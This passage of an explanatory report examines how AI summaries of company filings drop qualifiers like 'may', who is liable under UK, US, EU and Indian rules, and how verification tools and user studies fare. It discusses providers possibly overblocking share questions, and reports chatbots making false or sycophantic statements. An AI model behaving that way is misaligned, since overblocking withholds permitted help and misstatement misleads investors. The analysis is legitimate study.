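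Officials gave warnings before the results were available. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised a similar concern about traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data. Breeden has suggested exploring market-wide limits that would automatically slow or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

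### Companies that write for machines

Companies know that software reads their filings, and some have changed their wording because of it. Wei Jiang, in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, estimated each company's machine readership from expected automated downloads of its filings. In 2011 the researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative words that software could use to judge the tone of financial text. Companies with many machine readers then cut the listed words more than words that only ordinary dictionaries class as negative. The timing suggests that they were responding to the list. Voice-analysis software also rated managers at these companies as more positive and excited.

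If a company avoids the words on a word counter's list by writing that sales "came in below last year's level", the counter will miss the bad news but a language model will understand it. However, language models' summaries tend to drop context. A company could exploit this by placing a caveat far from the figure it qualifies, so that the filing is complete but many summaries leave the caveat out. A company that wants to be understood can put the caveat in the same sentence as the figure.

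There is less evidence on how companies write for language models than on how they wrote for software that counts words. Cao and Chen (2025) warn companies in *Harvard Business Review* that AI tools can infer their strategy from job advertisements and earnings calls that seem harmless. That gives managers a reason to say less. Tools that score evasiveness could instead encourage them to sound more certain, since the small model trained on EvasionBench often marked down direct answers that contained a hedge.

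Central banks face a similar choice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that AI agents may learn to predict people better than people can predict the agents, and recommends that central banks use less strategic ambiguity. This advice suits an institution that is vague on purpose, but Halden says "may" because it doesn't know what the regulator will decide, and it would mislead investors if it sounded sure.

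### Supervisors and newsrooms

Financial supervisors can use models to look for warning signs in more documents than their staff could read. ECB researchers compared word lists with two kinds of language model on every *Financial Stability Review* the bank published from 2004 to 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*. The GPT-based models identified risks and vulnerabilities more precisely. Company filings are likely to be harder to analyse, because a central bank writes these reviews to point out risks, while a company may prefer that readers overlook them.

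One way to screen filings is to compare a company's latest statement with its earlier ones. A model that drops hedging words can miss a real change or report one that didn't happen, as these invented Halden reports show.

| Spring report | Autumn report | What the model records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We may file this year" | "We have not filed" | A promise, then a failure to keep it | A false suspicion |
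| "We will file this year" | "We may file this year" | The same promise twice | A real retreat goes unnoticed |

A supervisor can clear up the false suspicion by opening the two reports, which takes some staff time. The missed retreat is harder to correct because the model raises no alert, so nobody has a reason to look. A supervisor who checked only the alerts would therefore not learn how many retreats the model had missed.

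Journalists who use models to screen filings face the same two errors, often with less time to check. After the tariff episode, CNBC said it had aired unconfirmed information while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time", according to Poynter. A newsroom in a similar hurry could publish a model's false alert that Halden had broken a promise. Brokers' digests and search summaries would then draw on the story. Even a model that would have read Halden's report correctly could repeat the error because it used the news instead.

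## Who is responsible for a wrong reading

An investor who loses money because an app's summary left out Halden's "may" has to find out whether anyone owed them an accurate summary. That depends more on where the summary appeared than on how wrong it was.

In the earlier illustration, the misled investor lost £3,000 on Halden instead of £600, so the missing word cost them £2,400. To recover it, they would usually have to show that somebody owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. They would also need proof of what the app showed them. A screenshot could decide the case, because the app may word its summary differently the next time they open it.

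### The regulatory perimeter

The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not. Britain defines it by activity, so the same rules can apply to a bank, a technology firm or, in Mills's example, a dentist. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that carries on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence.

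One of these activities is advising on investments, which means giving an investor an opinion on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. "Halden plans to file in the second half" normally counts as information because it reports an event without giving an opinion on the shares, whereas "Buy Halden before it files" is advice. Without such a distinction, any business that reported company news would need a licence.

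Under the FCA's perimeter guidance, information can amount to advice if the selection of facts tends to influence the investor's decision. A summary that keeps Halden's good news and omits its conditions is selective in this way, even though nobody chose the facts in order to persuade. It is unclear whether accidental selection by a model would count as advice.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports Mills's view that personal recommendations from a chatbot could make the boundary even less clear, and that continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice.

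American law starts from a wider definition. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who are paid to advise on securities or who regularly issue reports about them for pay. It excludes several groups, including publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation.

### One wrong sentence in four places

Suppose "Halden will file in the second half" appears in a general chatbot, a broker's app, Halden's own investor page and a paid newsletter. The table assumes the broker is authorised and Halden's shares trade on the main market of the country concerned. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints against British financial firms without charging the customer. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, oversees American brokers under the SEC.

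| Place | UK duty | UK route to compensation | US duty | US route to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Ordinary consumer and negligence law | A court claim that would be hard to win | Usually only general consumer and fraud law | A court claim that would be hard to win |
| Broker's app | Communications must be fair, clear and not misleading, and the Consumer Duty applies | A complaint to the broker, then the Ombudsman, or a court claim | FINRA's rules on fair and balanced communications | Arbitration |
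| Halden's investor page | No knowing or reckless misstatement in information published to the market | A court claim | No fraud under Rule 10b-5 | A court claim, often a class action |
| Paid newsletter | Financial rules if its main purpose is investment advice | The Ombudsman if the publisher is authorised | Usually only fraud law | A court claim, or a refund if the contract allows one |

#### The general chatbot

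*UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. A chatbot user therefore cannot take a complaint about the £2,400 to the Ombudsman. A user who paid for the chatbot could sue under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires reasonable care and skill in paid services, but many people use free versions. English courts also allow claims for careless statements, though usually only if the speaker took on responsibility towards the person who relied on the statement. Chatbot providers' terms generally try to exclude that responsibility.

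Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion that users receive no regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". The legal definition gives this argument some support, because it depends on what the provider's service does, not on what the provider calls it. A chatbot that answers "should I buy Halden?" with a case for buying has given a view on the merits of a particular share. The bare sentence about the filing is much less likely to count as regulated advice.

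An American case shows that a warning can help protect the provider from liability. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its output could be wrong. The case is only a rough guide to claims by investors, because the journalist had not believed the false statement, whereas a misled investor would have acted on what the model said.

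Treating the chatbot as an investment adviser might not help an American user recover the loss. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Advisers Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and get back what they paid, but not to recover damages. A user who paid $20 for a subscription might therefore recover only that amount.

#### The broker's app

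Investors have the clearest protection when a British broker gives them the wrong reading. Brokers must make their communications fair, clear and not misleading. The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, also requires them to avoid foreseeable harm and to help retail customers understand what they are told. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that regulated firms keep these responsibilities when they rely on an outside company's technology. The investor can therefore complain to the broker without finding out which model produced the error.

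Mondaq lists the Ombudsman among the routes to redress when a firm's use of AI breaks FCA rules. Complaining to the Ombudsman may work better than going to court. Private investors can sue over many breaches of FCA rules, but not over breaches of the Consumer Duty. A broker also has a defence to a claim under the rule requiring fair communications if it took reasonable steps to comply. The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so it has more room to compensate an investor whose broker was careful but wrong. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays only if a firm has failed and cannot meet claims itself.

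A notice that the broker "does not guarantee accuracy" does not cancel these duties, because FCA rules bar firms from contracting out of them. The notice could still matter as evidence of what the customer understood.

In the United States, FINRA Rule 2210 covers the missing "may" almost exactly, because it forbids brokers to "omit any material fact or qualification" if the omission would make a communication misleading. Under FINRA's guidance, firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI produces them. In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules, including the duty to supervise, apply to generative AI that they build or buy.

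The SEC's Regulation Best Interest sets a stricter duty for brokers who make recommendations. They must act in the retail customer's best interest. Robinhood states that Cortex makes no recommendations, so if a Cortex digest was wrong about Halden, probably only the communications rules would apply, unless it amounted to a recommendation in practice.

American customers generally cannot sue a broker just for breaking a FINRA rule. They can, however, bring a claim for negligence or misrepresentation to FINRA's arbitration service and use the rule as evidence of what a careful broker would have done. For claims of up to $50,000, one arbitrator normally decides the case from the documents alone, which makes a loss of this size practical to pursue.

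The SEC has not added a rule for AI summaries. In 2023 it proposed making brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have addressed software that puts the firm's interests first, but a summary can leave out a condition without any such conflict. In 2024 the SEC fined two advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, but neither case concerned errors made by AI.

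#### Halden's own investor page

A company's liability to people who trade its shares often depends on what its managers knew. Halden's duty for its website may therefore be less strict than an investor might expect, given that Halden knows its own plans best. In Britain, investors can claim for a misleading statement in information that a company publishes to the market only if they reasonably relied on the statement and a senior manager knew that it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. These rules cover official announcements and other material that the announcements refer to, so they may not cover a summary that a model adds to the website afterwards.

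Halden's managers wrote "may", and if they never looked at the page, they did not know that the model had removed the word. Their position would be weaker if an investor pointed out the error and they left the summary up.

American investors face a similar obstacle, because Rule 10b-5 requires intent to deceive or a high degree of recklessness. The safe harbor for forward-looking statements can raise the standard to actual knowledge. A careless broker may therefore have to compensate an investor when a careless company would not.

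The SEC's 2008 guidance on company websites confirmed that the anti-fraud rules apply to summaries, and suggested that companies identify a summary as such and link it to the fuller document. A company can also become responsible for another firm's material by helping to prepare it or by endorsing it. Halden is not normally responsible for how a broker's app interprets its report, but it could become responsible if it posted the app's summary on its website as a good account of its results.

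In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent over its chatbot's false statement that Jake Moffatt could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The case is sometimes taken as a sign that companies must answer for their chatbots, but Moffatt was buying a ticket from Air Canada, while Halden's investor was buying shares from a stranger on an exchange. Courts are usually more reluctant to make a company pay for careless words in cases like the investor's, since any number of people might trade on those words.

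#### The paid newsletter

Whether British law regulates a publication's investment advice depends on the publication's main purpose. A newspaper with a share column can be excluded, but a tip sheet whose principal purpose is to advise on investments or lead people to buy them cannot. If the tip sheet's publisher is authorised, a reader may be able to complain to the Ombudsman. If the publisher should have been authorised but was not, the reader can recover the subscription and compensation for having parted with that money. Recovering the £2,400 lost in the market would be much harder.

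In the United States, paying for a newsletter does not make its publisher the reader's adviser. The main authority is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money, but he went on publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the Advisers Act did not prohibit this, because the newsletters gave impersonal advice and contained genuine commentary rather than paid promotion. Issues came out irregularly, but the Court counted their circulation as regular because nothing showed that Lowe timed them to particular market events.

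*Lowe* predates chatbots by decades, but its reasoning helps separate two kinds of AI product. A digest that every subscriber receives in the same words resembles a newsletter, while an assistant that has access to a customer's holdings and explains what Halden's report means for their savings is much more like an adviser. OpenAI lets users link their brokerage accounts to ChatGPT, which makes the publisher's exclusion harder to rely on when the answers concern particular shares.

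### What the Mills Review recommended

Mills's review for the FCA, published on 6 July 2026, found that the British framework "remains sound". The firms and other organisations that took part mostly wanted the FCA to explain how its rules apply to AI. None of the firms asked for changes to the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a business.

Mills judged that the framework works where AI supports a person's decision, but comes under strain as software starts to prepare and carry out decisions. The regulatory perimeter is already under pressure before that point, because general-purpose chatbots can influence decisions without carrying on a regulated activity. The review also recorded the Law Commission's position that AI systems have no legal personality, so an investor cannot sue the model.

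Mills recommended that the FCA consider completing a review of general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The review would examine how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions and debts, what harm results and where the law has gaps. The FCA would then change its guidance, recommend a new perimeter to the government or leave things as they are.

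The FCA would also monitor how much people rely on AI and talk to providers about their plans, then move to supervision, intervention or enforcement if it found evidence of harm. One of its tools is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA regulation without requiring full authorisation. In principle, the Treasury could designate the summarising of company reports for private investors, and the FCA could then write rules for that activity alone.

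For the longer term, Mills went further and suggested that the FCA ask the government for direct powers under that regime and under the consumer and competition law that the Competition and Markets Authority now enforces. He also wanted stronger powers over the technology suppliers that financial firms depend on, as existing powers cover only risks to the whole system.

His seventh recommendation was a trusted public-interest service that would use AI to give people financial guidance and improve their financial skills. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, so a tighter regulatory perimeter could remove a poor source of help without providing a better one. A public service might explain to a Halden investor what "subject to discussions with the regulator" means, but it would need the same safeguards as a commercial app against leaving out conditions.

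### What the FCA has done since

The FCA responded on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes reports that the regulator was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice. The FCA set no deadline, and such a request does not give investors a right to compensation.

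Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quoted Rusu as saying, "Our answer is not simply to expand our remit". The regulator aimed to make the existing boundary clearer. Three days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported the same position from Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments. This position is in tension with Mills's advice to seek new powers, although he too thought guidance could achieve much.

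On the day of the speech, the FCA also published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn partly from its supervision of firms. The examples add no new requirements. Rusu separately wanted reports of major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports could reveal a fault that affected thousands of summaries, but a single customer's summary that left out the word "may" would probably not count as a major incident.

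*Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published in late November, sets out the regulator's expectations for AI agents and is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It warns that a company cannot avoid needing authorisation by calling itself a provider, according to Stan (2026) in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorisation at launch and others only as they develop.

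An app that only displays company news could therefore come within the regulatory perimeter when its developer adds a function that arranges trades. The customer could then have a regulated firm to complain to, even if the app's summary of Halden's report stayed the same.

Business Quarter reports that the FCA also plans a policy sprint, in which technology companies, financial firms and policymakers will work on rules for agents. None of the October or November announcements changed the regulatory perimeter, so the general chatbot's position in the comparison is the same.

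### The European Union and India

EU law also holds the investment firm responsible. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, said in a May 2024 statement that firms using AI to serve retail investors must still act in clients' best interests, and that their boards remain responsible, including when staff use outside tools. In 2025 ESMA warned investors that public AI tools can rely on outdated or inaccurate information, and advised them not to base decisions on such tools alone.

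The EU's AI Act puts some duties on AI providers themselves. Since 2 August 2026 they have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark generated content in a way software can detect, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with this rule. Neither duty would help a reader notice that a summary has left out a condition, because a sentence such as "Halden will file in the second half" can be correctly labelled as AI-generated and still be wrong.

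The Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" uses. In finance, these include judging whether individuals are creditworthy and pricing life and health insurance, but not summarising company reports.

European product liability law will cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Consumers will be able to claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data without proving negligence. These rules do not cover purely financial losses, so the Halden investor would still have to rely on national law.

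In February 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, whatever the scale of use and whether they build the tools or buy them. It also requires investment advisers and research analysts to tell clients how far they use AI. A broker cannot answer a complaint about Halden by blaming the model's supplier. But the rule applies only to firms the regulator already oversees, so it leaves the same gap around general chatbots as the British rules do.

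### Whether to extend the rules

The case for relying on existing duties is that they already cover the error without mentioning AI. A rule against misleading communications applies whether a trainee or a model leaves out the word "may", and it will still apply when today's models are obsolete. In International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*, Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, credits the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime with helping the regulator keep pace. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, asked for targeted clarification of how those duties apply when unregulated technology companies are in the supply chain. Some of its members thought that even new guidance should respond only to problems for which there is evidence.

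These arguments are persuasive for the broker's app but much less so for the chatbot. Most of the duties they rely on apply to authorised firms, so those firms' satisfaction with the rules is weak evidence that people using services outside the regulatory perimeter have enough protection.

Supporters of a wider regulatory perimeter argue that customers should be protected wherever a tool influences their decisions. If the same sentence from two tools causes two customers the same loss, it seems arbitrary that only one of them can go to the Ombudsman. Sophie Legrand-Green, a head of consumer protection policy quoted in mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*, says that free AI tools offer "personalised-sounding answers at scale" while the rules constrain regulated firms. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*,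 Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, also calls for a level playing field. Regulated firms would benefit if their free competitors faced higher costs, but that does not invalidate the comparison between the two customers.

A narrower proposal would give AI providers duties of their own without treating them as full financial firms. The argument is that only the provider can fix some faults. A broker can prompt the model for caveats, which reduced decision flips in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but it cannot retrain the model to address the errors that remain. A provider also serves many apps, so one improvement could help all their users.

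However, the provider may have no control over the rest of the product. If a broker allows only three short bullets for each report, that limit may have caused the summary to omit Halden's condition. Making the provider pay for every such omission would hold it liable for the effects of a layout it never saw. Sharing responsibility according to who could have prevented the error would be fairer, but it would make individual claims slower and more expensive unless the customer could first recover the full loss from the broker.

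Opponents of tighter rules worry that a provider facing liability might block questions about individual shares rather than improve its answers. Users who can afford an adviser would lose little, but others might turn to friends or paid influencers, who could be worse guides than a chatbot. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk, also quoted by International Adviser, replies that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the advice gap unless it understands the client. A chatbot may be inadequate as an adviser and still be better than the alternatives.

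Much of this dispute depends on facts that regulators could collect. They do not know how often general chatbots go beyond giving information and recommend particular shares. They could find out from a representative sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. If such recommendations are a routine part of the service rather than rare accidents, the case for treating chatbots as mere information tools is much weaker.

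The amount of harm is harder to establish, partly because the perimeter affects which harms are recorded. Mills wants intervention to depend on evidence such as observed consumer harm. A broker's customer who is misled can complain to the Ombudsman, which records the complaint, but a misled chatbot user has no equivalent body to complain to. Low complaint numbers would therefore not show that chatbots are safe. The FCA would have to look for harm outside the perimeter by surveying users and checking what happened after they acted on an answer.

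Nobody knows what users would do if providers withdrew. Private investors traded less during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some waited rather than turning at once to another source. But an outage lasts hours, while a permanent restriction would give people time to find a replacement. A trial could limit share recommendations for some users, leave company summaries available to everyone, and test whether people moved to better sources, worse ones or none.

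## Checks, labels and warnings, and which errors they catch

Developers and brokers can try to catch a misreading before an investor sees it, or help the investor catch it. Most automatic checks built for finance test numbers. They can do this well, but testing numbers won't reveal that a summary has left out the word "may".

### Wrong numbers

A language model that checks another model's arithmetic can also make mistakes, so *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) leaves the final decision to a conventional program. American companies file the figures in their accounts in a format called XBRL, which tags each figure with what it measures, its period and its unit. VeriFin uses these tags in five steps to test a model's answer to a question such as what Apple's total operating expenses were in financial year 2025.

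1. **Retrieval.** The software searches only the relevant Apple filing and picks out the passages and table rows that mention operating expenses.
2. **Answer.** A language model drafts an answer from those passages. The later steps treat it as unproven.
3. **Plan.** A language model proposes the figures and the formula that the question needs. The formula must come from the question itself, from the filing's own tagged record of which items add up to which totals, from a library of standard definitions or from a definition in the filing's text.
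4. **Matching.** The software looks up each figure among the tagged facts. Apple reported $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. These filed values replace whatever the model had read.
5. **Arithmetic.** A solver, a program that works out whether a set of equations can all hold at once, compares the total of $62,151 million with the drafted answer. It allows a difference of $0.5 million for rounding.

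VeriFin accepts the answer if it matches and rejects it if it does not. The software abstains if it cannot find a figure or an unambiguous formula.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. Coverage is the share of questions on which VeriFin reached a decision, and accuracy is the share of those decisions that were right.

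| Question set | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600 questions) | 98.8% | 92.2% | 46 | 0 |
| TAT-DQA (403 questions) | 80.1% | 83.0% | 55 | 0 |
| FinanceBench (67 questions) | 80.6% | 83.3% | 9 | 0 |

VeriFin's only errors were rejections of correct answers. In one case, it checked a correct figure for 2025 against the facts for 2026. A language model acting as judge did much worse on Qwen3-30B's answers to the XBRLFiling questions, accepting 87 wrong answers and only 166 correct ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct ones. The judge accepted just one wrong answer from GPT-5.5 on the same questions, so VeriFin's advantage nearly disappeared.

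VeriFin would probably decide a smaller share of investors' questions than of the test questions. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same tagged relationships that VeriFin uses to find formulas, and 19 of the 59 financial measures in VeriFin's library are specific to FinanceBench. Some of the perfect scores are also based on few cases. For two of the models, VeriFin accepted only ten FinanceBench answers. All ten were correct, but that result is consistent with a true rate as low as 69%.

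Arithmetic errors are also a small part of the problem. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 190 wrong answers from AI agents that analyse companies. It classified only two as mainly errors of calculation or sign, and 145 as the result of missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. FinVerify therefore adds checks on dates, sources, units and definitions. On Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to XBRLFiling, it had 99.3% coverage and 97.0% accuracy, and accepted one wrong answer. On FinanceBench, it had 74.6% coverage and 80.0% accuracy, and accepted four wrong answers.

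Guan and colleagues also tested FinVerify on 357 longer analyses, including the 190 wrong ones. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong analyses, while a model acting as judge accepted 120. But FinVerify also rejected 65 correct analyses, and the judge rejected 12. Guan and colleagues had designed the checks around those 190 errors, so FinVerify may do less well on new errors.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits each answer into single claims, checks each against the source and rewrites those that fail. Across three question sets, an average of 4.1% of the claims in its answers were contradicted or unsupported, compared with about 19% for GPT-4o. Better search explains part of the gap. On one set, giving GPT-4o the same search results cut its rate from 18.6% to 11.3%, while FinGround's was 3.6%. FinGround has trouble detecting small numerical errors. In a test of 50 invented values within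 5% of the true figure, it caught 71%.

### Dropped qualifications

A number checker has nothing to test in the sentence about Halden. "Halden will file in the second half" contains no amount, unit or formula, and although it names a period, it gives no reported figure for that period. VeriFin would have to abstain at the planning step. It would also have to abstain on the faithful version, "Halden believes its data may support a filing", so its output could not distinguish the two. Hall and colleagues left out questions that needed only qualitative interpretation, so VeriFin's accuracy figures do not cover sentences like these.

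A correct number can also pass the check when its caveat is missing. Marlow's "Revenue up 12%" is correct, so VeriFin would probably accept it even if the summary didn't mention the acquisition.

FinGround checks prose, but hedged wording, such as "may" and "could potentially" in risk disclosures, accounted for 52% of its false alarms. Making the model write more firmly could reduce these alarms, but it would be the wrong fix.

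Error rates for AI-written research can hide the same gap. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 large companies over 12 quarters. Software then extracted 77,272 claims and compared them with the official documents that the agents had used. It sorted the claims into eight kinds:

- figures for the current period
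- numerical comparisons
- comparisons without numbers
- causes
- management guidance
- descriptions
- analytical judgments
- statements about the memo's own sources and limits

Depending on the agent, the documents contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims. That sounds low, but between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. People who reviewed 200 of the contradictions confirmed 188. If errors fell at random, the chance of at least one in a memo would be:

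1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong and *n* is the number of claims in a memo. DeepSeek's memos had about 48 claims each and an error rate of 1.17%, so the formula gives a 43% chance that a memo contains an error, close to the 40% observed. For Codex, OpenAI's agent, the formula gives 68%, but only 37% of its memos had an error because its errors were clustered in fewer memos.

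These rates do not count a bad interpretation as an error. One memo called the investment view of Home Depot "constructive", a word that may matter more to an investor than any figure in the memo. The software marked this claim "not applicable" because no single fact could confirm or refute it. Claims with that mark still count in the total, which lowers the error rate slightly. Without them, Codex's rate would be 2.2% instead of 1.77%.

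Lost qualifications can also go uncounted. If the documents support a claim's central statement but the software cannot confirm a qualifier, the claim counts as "partially verified", not as an error. Between 27% and 42% of the claims had this label. None of the 1,063 contradictions came from the check that compares claims with management's guidance. The agents may have reported guidance accurately, or the check may be poor at finding such errors. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found guidance errors, such as two swapped rows in a table of forecasts.

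*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a system of nine AI agents that answers questions about financial reports, applies a stricter rule. One agent judges whether the evidence fully supports a drafted sentence. It is instructed never to count hedged or partial support as full support, and to judge the sentence as written rather than a more modest version of it. Under this rule, Halden's "may support a filing" does not count as full support for "Halden will file", so the system would withhold the sentence. "Halden believes its data may support a filing, subject to talks with the regulator" should pass.

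CLAIR-Fin applies the rule to a draft before other agents debate it and again before publication. Removing the final check lowered the share of content supported by the evidence from 0.889 to 0.845. But that check covers every kind of unsupported claim, and Faria and colleagues did not test the rule on hedges separately. All 500 of their questions also came from one report by Bangladesh's central bank. A useful test would give the judge pairs of summaries, one faithful and one firmer than the source, and count how often it passed only the faithful one. FinGround's false alarms suggest that a judge might reject both.

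The rule would not help with Marlow, because the filing fully supports "Revenue up 12%". The caveat-keeping prompt and the source audit that Lee and colleagues tested partly address that kind of omission.

Better tagging could in principle help with both companies. XBRL tags record what a figure measures, but not whether managers presented a plan as a belief or made it depend on a regulator. If Halden tagged its filing plan as conditional, a program could flag any summary that omitted the condition. Someone would still have to decide which conditions to tag, and a company could tag so many that the tags became boilerplate.

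### Overcommitment

FinVerify rejects a claim only when it can prove a violation, and it abstains when required evidence is missing.

Abstention works less well when the evidence conflicts. CLAIR-Fin ranks its sources by the type of claim, so if a table gives 6.27% and a chart seems to show 7%, it uses the table. No ranking can settle whether Marlow "is growing fast", because both growth figures are correct and the dispute is about which one matters. A four-label checker can at least label the evidence "conflicting evidence", although the models Xu tested often failed to use that label.

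CLAIR-Fin declined to answer 5.4% of its questions and still gave wrong answers to 11.8%. It also calculates a risk score for each claim, and the score should be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. The correlation between the score and correctness was −0.072, where −1 would be a perfect warning and 0 no warning. With 500 questions, chance could explain a correlation that small.

### Silent readings

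In the data that Guan and colleagues used, an agent had to say how significant one of Caterpillar's divisions was. It calculated the division's share of the whole company's revenue, which was 19.1%. The expected answer was the division's share of the reportable segments' total revenue, which was 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both totals and its arithmetic was correct, so repeating the calculation would not have exposed the problem.

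FinVerify can catch such an answer if the question or the program's library defines the term. VeriFin abstains if it cannot find an unambiguous formula. But neither program can confirm what the user meant. If an investor asks how fast Marlow grew, meaning its existing business, a checker may use total revenue, find a clear formula and accept 12%. The data-matching prompt that Yadav and colleagues tested can help, but it also produces many unnecessary questions. An assistant can avoid some of those questions by stating its interpretation in the answer, as in "Total revenue, including the acquisition, rose 12%".

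### False sources

Guo and colleagues warn that FinGround's label "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the retrieved source. FinGround would therefore label a summary of the forged Marlow press release "supported" if the search had returned the forgery.

A checker that uses official filings has an advantage here. If the forged release had said that Marlow's revenue reached $64 million last quarter, VeriFin could reject the claim because the filed figure is $56 million. But the release raises a forecast instead, and the accounts contain no figure to check it against, so VeriFin would have to abstain.

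Official filings can also be false. MQ Associates reported a profit for 2002 and later corrected it to a loss, and a checker would have accepted the profit until the correction. When a company restates a figure, FinGround uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict, but it cannot catch the error before then.

### Putting the original sentence beside the summary

Halden's sentence is 18 words long, so an app could easily show it under the summary. A reader could then notice, without opening the report, that the summary left out "may".

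In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people AI verdicts on eight general claims. For each claim, participants could open two source documents in the same window before choosing to use the verdict or do more research. Among participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that gave links to outside pages, 10–28% of people clicked. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that people are much more willing to read a source if it is already on the page.

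Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell some right verdicts from wrong ones. Every group had the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents helped. Participants were paid to evaluate claims, and someone glancing at a share price on a phone may be less careful.

Written explanations made people check less. Of those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, against 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation. A fluent summary may similarly make readers feel they don't need the original sentence, which is a reason to show that sentence without requiring a click.

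Quoting the original sentence beside the summary lets readers spot a missing "may", but not a caveat that appears elsewhere in the source. Marlow's "revenue rose 12%" would match its summary, while the caveat sat in another paragraph. A quotation from a forged release would make the forgery look better sourced.

### Displaying the model's confidence

People respond to certainty scores. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when the stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% when it was below. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty did not go with correct verdicts, so in this experiment the score did not help participants tell which verdicts were correct. There were only eight claims, so differences between them could account for part of the 16-point gap. Explaining in words why the system was uncertain did not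 detectably change how often participants used its verdict.

A certainty score is therefore useful only if it is lower when the model is wrong, and on open claims it may not be. Xu's panel, for example, gave its one-sided verdict on face masks with near certainty. Investors may also read "Halden will file (95% confident)" as a 95% chance of a filing, when the figure may measure only the model's confidence that it has read the report correctly.

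### Labels and disclaimers

Telling people that they are dealing with AI seems to change little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Participants saw either no label, a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning with a sentence about the harm this can do.

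The researchers measured effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' average answers by the typical spread of the answers. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot | Belief that the user was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
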